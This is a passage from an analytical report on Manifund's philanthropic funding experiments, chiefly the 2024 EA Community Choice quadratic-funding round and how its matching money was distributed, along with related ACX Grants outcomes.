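Manifund had much the same result with a $6,000 essay contest it ran with the newsletter ChinaTalk. Entrants had to make a bold prediction about China's future, and investors could bet on the best essays. No investors took part, and the certificates confused the writers. Only nine entries appear on Manifund's site, and most made little use of concrete predictions. Lily Ottinger won with "Sino-Soviet Split 2.0". Manifund admitted that the contest was only its third priority, which may explain some of the delays but probably not the lack of investors.

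The essay contest is weak evidence against certificates in general, because essays cost little to write and their writers hardly need investors. The ACX market was a fairer test because its project founders did need money, and 12 of them raised some of it there. Whether investors had chosen well depended on the prizes.

### Did anyone pay the prizes?

Manifund had told investors to expect prizes in 2025. The next ACX Grants round did not open until that summer. *Apply For An ACX Grant 2025* (Alexander, 2025) included a form for the 2024 projects to request retroactive funding. Alexander joked that he had forgotten about the projects until Austin Chen reminded him.

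The new round funded 42 of 654 applications. In the announcement, *ACX Grants Results 2025*, Alexander (2025) wrote that he had not "gotten to the impact certificates yet" and would announce them later. Astral Codex Ten's *Sitemap* (2026) lists no post from January to mid-April 2026 with a payout mentioned in its title. He could have announced one in an open thread, and the other funders could have paid prizes without him, so it is unclear whether the investors received anything.

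In the 2025 call, Alexander planned to make some grants in return for a claim on future shares if the recipient was, or became, a company. Some earlier grantees had become valuable businesses, and he wanted to put any profits into later rounds. The call did not offer rejected applicants a new impact market. The plan still involved investing in charitable projects, but it no longer required a philanthropist to decide afterward what the work had been worth.

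### What the grantees achieved

Alexander collected updates on the 33 direct grants in mid-2025. He marked four as having sent none, and a few others sent very little or asked him to keep the details private. The results below come from his *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* and are mostly the grantees' own accounts.

| Project | Grant | Result by mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HealthLearn, online training for health workers | $25,000 | More than 11,000 workers in Nigeria had finished its course on newborn care |
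| Innovate Animal Ag, technology for animal welfare | $100,000 | A US egg producer had adopted a way to detect male chicks before they hatch |
| Tax credits for kidney donors | $50,000 | Supporters had reintroduced a bill in the House of Representatives |
| Anti-mosquito drones | $20,000 | The sonar could track mosquitoes, but no drone had yet killed one |
| Land reform | $5,000 | The grantee had found no farmland to buy for tenant farmers |
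| Better flu vaccines | $30,000 | The grantee had decided that he could not change the World Health Organization's choice of strains |
| Low-cost imaging of single cells | $25,000 | The researchers could not accept the grant and returned it |

HealthLearn has some of the best evidence. The grant helped it get government approvals and complete an evaluation, which found that birth attendants gave better care after taking the course. Using its own model, HealthLearn estimates that the program is 24 times as cost-effective as giving people cash. Alexander estimated that better obstetric care had saved between a few dozen and a few hundred lives.

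Innovate Animal Ag's results are larger but harder to credit to ACX Grants. Outside evaluators estimated that it had brought the new technology to the US more than seven years early, and that this would eventually spare over 2 billion chicks. But Open Philanthropy was already funding the organization, and Alexander wondered how much difference his grant had made.

The advocacy groups impressed him most. Good Ancestors had testified on AI safety before the Australian Senate, and he thought its influence on the government repaid much of the cost of all the ACX grants. But he noted that lobbyists may just be better than scientists at sounding successful. Advocacy results are also uncertain. When he wrote the updates, thinly traded prediction markets gave the kidney bill a 45% chance of passing. When he announced the 2025 grants, they gave it a 25% chance of passing that year. He still gave the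 bill's supporters another $94,000, and he renewed his funding for Good Ancestors and the Zanzibar project.

There is less to report on the AI grants. Apart Research and Tarbell were two of the four grantees that sent no update, though both were still operating. Alexander wrote only that the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop had gone ahead successfully.

He had hoped to find talent that others overlooked, so he was disappointed that people with strong credentials had usually done better than small, scrappy startups. He also wrote that when he had liked an idea but doubted it would lead to anything, he had nearly always been right to doubt it.

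Alexander tried to check whether the first two rounds had been worth their combined cost of about $3 million. The startups among his grantees were worth about $50 million, and an early investor might have owned 5% of them, or $2.5 million. A fifth of the grants had gone to would-be startups, so he valued the charitable work at four times that stake, or $10 million. He called this a sanity check. It provides almost no evidence about the 2024 grants, because much of the $50 million came from Manifold, which he had funded in 2021.

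## EA Community Choice: a matching round steered by small donors

In August and September 2024, Manifund ran a $200,000 funding round in which members of the EA community chose the projects. An anonymous donor supplied the money. Participants gave away half of it in budgets of $100 to $800, and their gifts determined how Manifund divided the other half, the matching pool.

A few grantmakers, such as Open Philanthropy, EA Funds and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, made most of the decisions about EA funding. Chen (2024), in *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice*, suspected that local knowledge got lost this way. He suggested that participants reward projects that had already helped them, though they could use any standard they liked. Projects qualified if they helped people learn about the movement, meet others in it or do more good, even if they did not call themselves EA.

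### Who could give

Anyone could claim $100. Manifund added another $100 for each of the following:

- pledging to give away 10% of one's income
- organizing an EA group
- having at least 100 karma, a score based on other users' votes, on the EA Forum
- volunteering at an EA conference, Future Forum or Manifest
- working full time for an EA organization or on an EA grant
- having done any of these things before 2022
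- having opened a Manifund account before August 2024

More than 350 people had registered interest by the time Manifund opened claims on August 21, according to its page for the round, *EA Community Choice*. The day before, Chen had told someone that people could sign up at any time until the matching began, but the $100,000 ran out within hours. That is not surprising, since the money came to less than $300 per registrant. Latecomers could still give their own money until September 3, and those donations also counted toward the match.

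### The matching rule

Manifund divides the matching pool using quadratic funding, which favors projects with many donors. It takes the square root of each gift to a project, adds up the roots and squares the total. Each project's share of the pool is proportional to this score.

Suppose nine people give a project $100 each. The square root of 100 is 10, so the roots add up to 90 and the score is 90 squared, or 8,100. If one person gives another project $900, the root is 30 and the score is 900. Both projects have raised the same amount, but the first gets nine times the match.

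The standard formula also subtracts the donations. With that subtraction, the first project would score 7,200 and the second zero, because a project with only one donor gets no match. Manifund's announcement left out the subtraction, which matters for projects with one or two donors but hardly at all for popular ones.

Chen called quadratic funding "theoretically optimal" and pointed to its record in the cryptocurrency world. Vitalik Buterin, who cofounded the cryptocurrency Ethereum and helped devise quadratic funding, had been pleased with an earlier round on the platform Gitcoin. In *Review of Gitcoin Quadratic Funding Round 3* (2019), he wrote that he thought the round's donors had recognized the value of community and education projects better than the Ethereum Foundation had.

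The round violated two of the theory's assumptions. Most participants were giving away money they could not keep rather than spending their own, and the pool was far too small to pay every project in full.

### Should donors split their gifts?

One participant asked how widely to spread a budget. Ross Rheingans-Yoo, one of Manifund's directors, answered that people should give in proportion to merit, so a project that would use extra money three times as well as another should get three times as much.

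A commenter, harfe, replied with a counterexample in which three donors have $1 each and the matching pool is $3. Donor Y gives to project B and donor Z gives to project C. Donor X likes projects A and B equally and thinks C is useless, so the advice is for X to give 50 cents each to A and B.

If X gives the whole dollar to B instead, B scores 4 and C scores 1, so 80% of the pool goes to a project X likes. If X splits the dollar, A scores 0.5, B about 2.9 and C still 1. A and B together then get only 77% of the pool, so X does better by ignoring the advice.

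Rheingans-Yoo agreed that his rule could fail when projects compete for a fixed pool, but expected the error to be small if each project was small relative to the pool. That condition did not hold, because one project ended up with a quarter of the pool. The rule also fails in harfe's example when the pool is unlimited. Under the standard formula, A and B would end up with a total of $4 if X gave the whole dollar to B and about $3.41 if X split it, because a gift attracts a bigger match at a project that already has other supporters.

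Chen told people that a donor's first dollar to a project counts as much toward the match as the next three dollars together, or the five after that, and that they could otherwise ignore the equation. This is a good reason to spread money across projects with similar support.

### Where the matching money went

Manifund paid $99,230 from its EA Community Choice account to 54 projects. The median payment was about $480. Four projects received 64% of the money: Lightcone Infrastructure ($24,628), Act I ($14,830), Connect For Animals ($14,216) and New Roots Institute ($10,071).

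The table sorts the payments by cause, based mostly on the projects' titles. Lightcone has its own row because it runs both the AI Alignment Forum and more general projects, including the forum LessWrong and the events venue Lighthaven.

| Cause | Projects | Match | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | 14 | $38,827 | 39% |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 1 | $24,628 | 25% |
| AI | 11 | $18,940 | 19% |
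| Events on AI and animals | 2 | $2,029 | 2% |
| Everything else | 26 | $14,806 | 15% |

AI's share was about a fifth, or 46% if all of Lightcone's work counts as AI work. Either figure is well below the three quarters of Manifund's 2023 money that went to technical AI safety. Without Act I, the AI projects would have received about $4,100. Six proposals to build EA communities in China, New Zealand, Latvia, Sweden and Nigeria and among Christians shared about $4,300, which seems little for a round meant for community projects.

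The round's page shows a much larger total, $978,000, but it almost certainly includes gifts from outside the round. Lightcone alone later received more than $200,000 through its page on the site, including two gifts of $50,000, according to its director's account on Manifund.

### Why four projects got so much

When gifts are the same size, a project with twice as many donors gets four times the match. This explains most of the concentration.

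Connect For Animals, a website for people who want to help end factory farming, received 51 gifts totaling $6,788, according to its founder's account on Manifund. Under the announced rule, its score was about 293,000, so it received roughly 5 cents of match per point. At that rate, a project would need about ten gifts of $100 to receive the median match. Connect For Animals had about five times as many gifts and received 30 times as much in matching funds. Matching all 54 projects in full would have cost around $2 million.

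The same $10 gift could therefore add very different amounts to a project's match. It added about $140 for Connect For Animals, but would have added only about $30 for a project with ten gifts of $100. The rule gave small projects less help than readers might expect from the phrase "small donors", though its supporters would say this is right, since a project that helps many people deserves more.

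Lightcone received 62 gifts totaling $12,509 in the months before its match, according to its director's earlier records on Manifund. If they all counted, Lightcone's match should have been twice as large as Connect For Animals' match, but it was 1.7 times as large. Manifund may have excluded some early gifts or combined several from the same person, but the result is close to what the announced rule predicts.

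It is less clear why Act I did so well. Manifund's *Act I* describes an experiment in which people and several AI models talk in the same online channels, so researchers can see how the models behave together. Some of its donors gave much more than a community budget. One Manifund account gave $3,200 around the time of the round, and if that gift counted, it added as much to the sum of square roots as nearly six gifts of $100. Act I's organizer withdrew almost $65,000 from a Manifund account, mostly in 2024, so the match was probably a fairly small part of the project's support.

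New Roots Institute trains students to campaign against factory farming. According to their accounts on Manifund, one of its employees gave it her entire $200 budget, and two other participants gave it all they had, $200 and $100. A fourth participant reported giving a full $200 to Connect For Animals. Four accounts are a small sample, but they suggest that some people joined the round to support one organization.

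Chen thought it reasonable for projects to recruit their followers on social media, and hoped the round would attract new people. But this means the match partly measures how well an organization can mobilize its supporters. A project with a large mailing list has an advantage over an equally useful project without one, and people who support a single project have not compared it with the others. That weakens the case that the round drew on local knowledge.

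### Cheating, trading and giving to oneself

Lorenzo Buonanno, a commenter on the announcement, asked how Manifund would check people's claims to larger budgets. Chen planned to mostly take people at their word, perhaps with a quick check that each person existed. He pointed out that nobody could withdraw the money for personal use, so the worst outcome was that some people would direct more of it than they deserved. He also reserved the right to change the rules if people exploited them. He considered requiring participants in a later round to put in $10 of their own money, which they would lose if they lied.

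Fake accounts were a more serious risk than exaggerated credentials. An $800 donation from one account would give an otherwise unfunded project a score of 800, but splitting it equally among eight accounts would raise the score to 6,400. Chen said Manifund would watch for suspicious signups, and that public donations would let others spot odd patterns.

Trading votes is harder to detect and may not feel like cheating. Suppose two organizers have $100 each. If both give only to their own projects, each project scores 100. If each gives $50 to both projects, each project scores 200, although it still receives only $100 in donations. Jason, who had been a micro-regrantor in the ACX impact market, asked for explicit rules because most people would see such a deal as harmless. Neel Nanda had assumed it was basically fine, at least if both people cared somewhat about each other's projects. Chen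 admitted he had no clever way to prevent collusion. He had chosen quadratic funding partly because an unusual, fairly well-tested mechanism would get people interested.

Manifund allowed gifts to one's own project and asked only that donors disclose them in a comment. Oliver Habryka, Lightcone's director, gave Lightcone $750 of his $800. Under the announced matching rule, that gift probably added about $1,300 to Lightcone's match. The founder of Connect For Animals divided his $400 among 14 other projects, nearly all of them about animals. Self-dealing therefore cannot explain either project's success, though it does make the gifts less informative about what the wider community valued.

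### The anonymous donor and Manifund's controls

Patrick Gruban, who worked at an EA organization, worried about taking money from an unknown person so soon after FTX collapsed. Recipients would have to trust Manifund to judge the donor as they would themselves. He also thought some groups might not want to be associated with Manifest.

Chen described the donor as a committed member of the community whom he deeply respected, and said the money did not come from FTX. Nanda vouched for the donor behind Manifund's regranting program, but noted that the EA Community Choice donor might be someone else. Chen also replied that using the same funding site as Manifest did not imply support for the conference; one of the conference's critics had himself raised money on Manifund.

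Jason thought Gruban had a point about anonymous money, especially since Manifund was unusually willing to take risks. But he expected most projects to receive less than $10,000, an amount that charities would normally accept without investigating the donor. Gruban answered that even a small grant could be a large part of a local group's income and could cause trouble with its members. The payouts support Jason's estimate, since only four projects got a match of more than $10,000.

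Gruban then read Manifund's public internal documents. Board notes described the charity as "technically underwater", apparently by $42,789, once it had set aside donations it still owed. He saw no sign of an independent board, and in one document about operations he found no checks on donors or recipients. In a note about possibly handling money for the Long-Term Future Fund, a staff member, evidently Rachel Weinberg, described Manifund's accounting as pretty loose. She was also wary of "having millions of dollars controlled by my 21 year old self" and Chen.

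Gruban found no evidence of serious wrongdoing and credited Manifund for publishing unflattering notes. Still, he saw a moderate chance that Manifund would fail to pay what it owed or get into trouble with the tax authorities, and he did not want to take part. Jason thought these weaknesses mattered more to Manifund's donors than to its grantees, who had little to lose if they did not count on the money before it arrived.

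The failure Gruban feared did not happen in this round. Connect For Animals, for instance, withdrew $21,004, the sum of its 51 gifts and its match. Manifund ended both 2023 and 2024 with positive net assets. That is reassuring about its ability to pay but does not resolve the criticism of its governance.

Jason also asked how carefully Manifund checked the small foreign organizations in the round. Chen said staff did a brief online search as part of their review and, for grants of about $10,000 or more, usually also relied on what the donors or regrantors knew. He conceded that he might have missed a false claim to a Yale degree. Public comments provided another check, and Manifund had paused two of its roughly 160 grants after outsiders raised concerns. Inviting public comments is sensible, but it works best for projects that somebody online already knows.

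### How one couple spent $600

A participant called Arepo received $600, while his partner was too late to claim anything. They went through the projects separately, compared notes over three "date nights" and gave money to 17 projects. Three received $100 each: a blogger's past work on Covid, a program for starting new charities, and New Roots. Nine received only $10 each. The couple thought a visible sign of support was worth more than a slightly larger gift.

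In *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative*, Arepo (2024) found the animal welfare proposals substantially more convincing than those about AI and the long-term future. The animal welfare teams tended to have relevant experience, near-term goals and clear steps for reaching them. He acknowledged being relatively skeptical about the danger from AI, and guessed that the best AI projects already had funding elsewhere. One reader thought AI work looked worse because the field was younger. Arepo doubted this, since EA community building had received far less money than AI and its proposals were no worse.

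His judgment fits the large share of the match that went to animals, but it is only one couple's view, and the two often disagreed. He would have liked more proposals on global health, and he concluded that EA still had many promising ideas with little or no funding.

Arepo took a "very dim view" of people who gave most of their budgets to themselves. He valued the round mainly for the information in people's choices, and thought such gifts turned it into a race to claim money first. His partner was more forgiving when a donor had benefited from a group's work than when individuals were paying themselves.

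The couple published notes even on the projects they rejected, and some applicants found the notes useful. The head of an EA group for Christians said the feedback had encouraged him to be more open about funding proposals. An employee of the research organization Rethink Priorities corrected Arepo's assumption that an organization seeking money for a particular project must consider it too low a priority to fund from its main budget. Rethink Priorities had little unrestricted money and had picked small projects that suited the round.

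Jason, too, found that the round differed from an ordinary grant competition. Many applicants were volunteers with other jobs, some in poorer countries and far from the movement's centers. He thought a few hundred dollars could help them do much more and would show them that others valued their work. This is probably the best argument for the smaller payments, although the matching rule sent most of the pool elsewhere.

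### No second round

Chen had said that a good turnout would make Manifund much keener to repeat the experiment, which would need a pool of at least $100,000 to be worthwhile. Manifund does not seem to have published a review of the round or held another, though lack of interest was not the obstacle, since people had claimed the first budgets within hours. By late November 2026, it had made no further matching payments from the Manifund account, which still held $866. Manifund returned to regranting for its main program in 2025.
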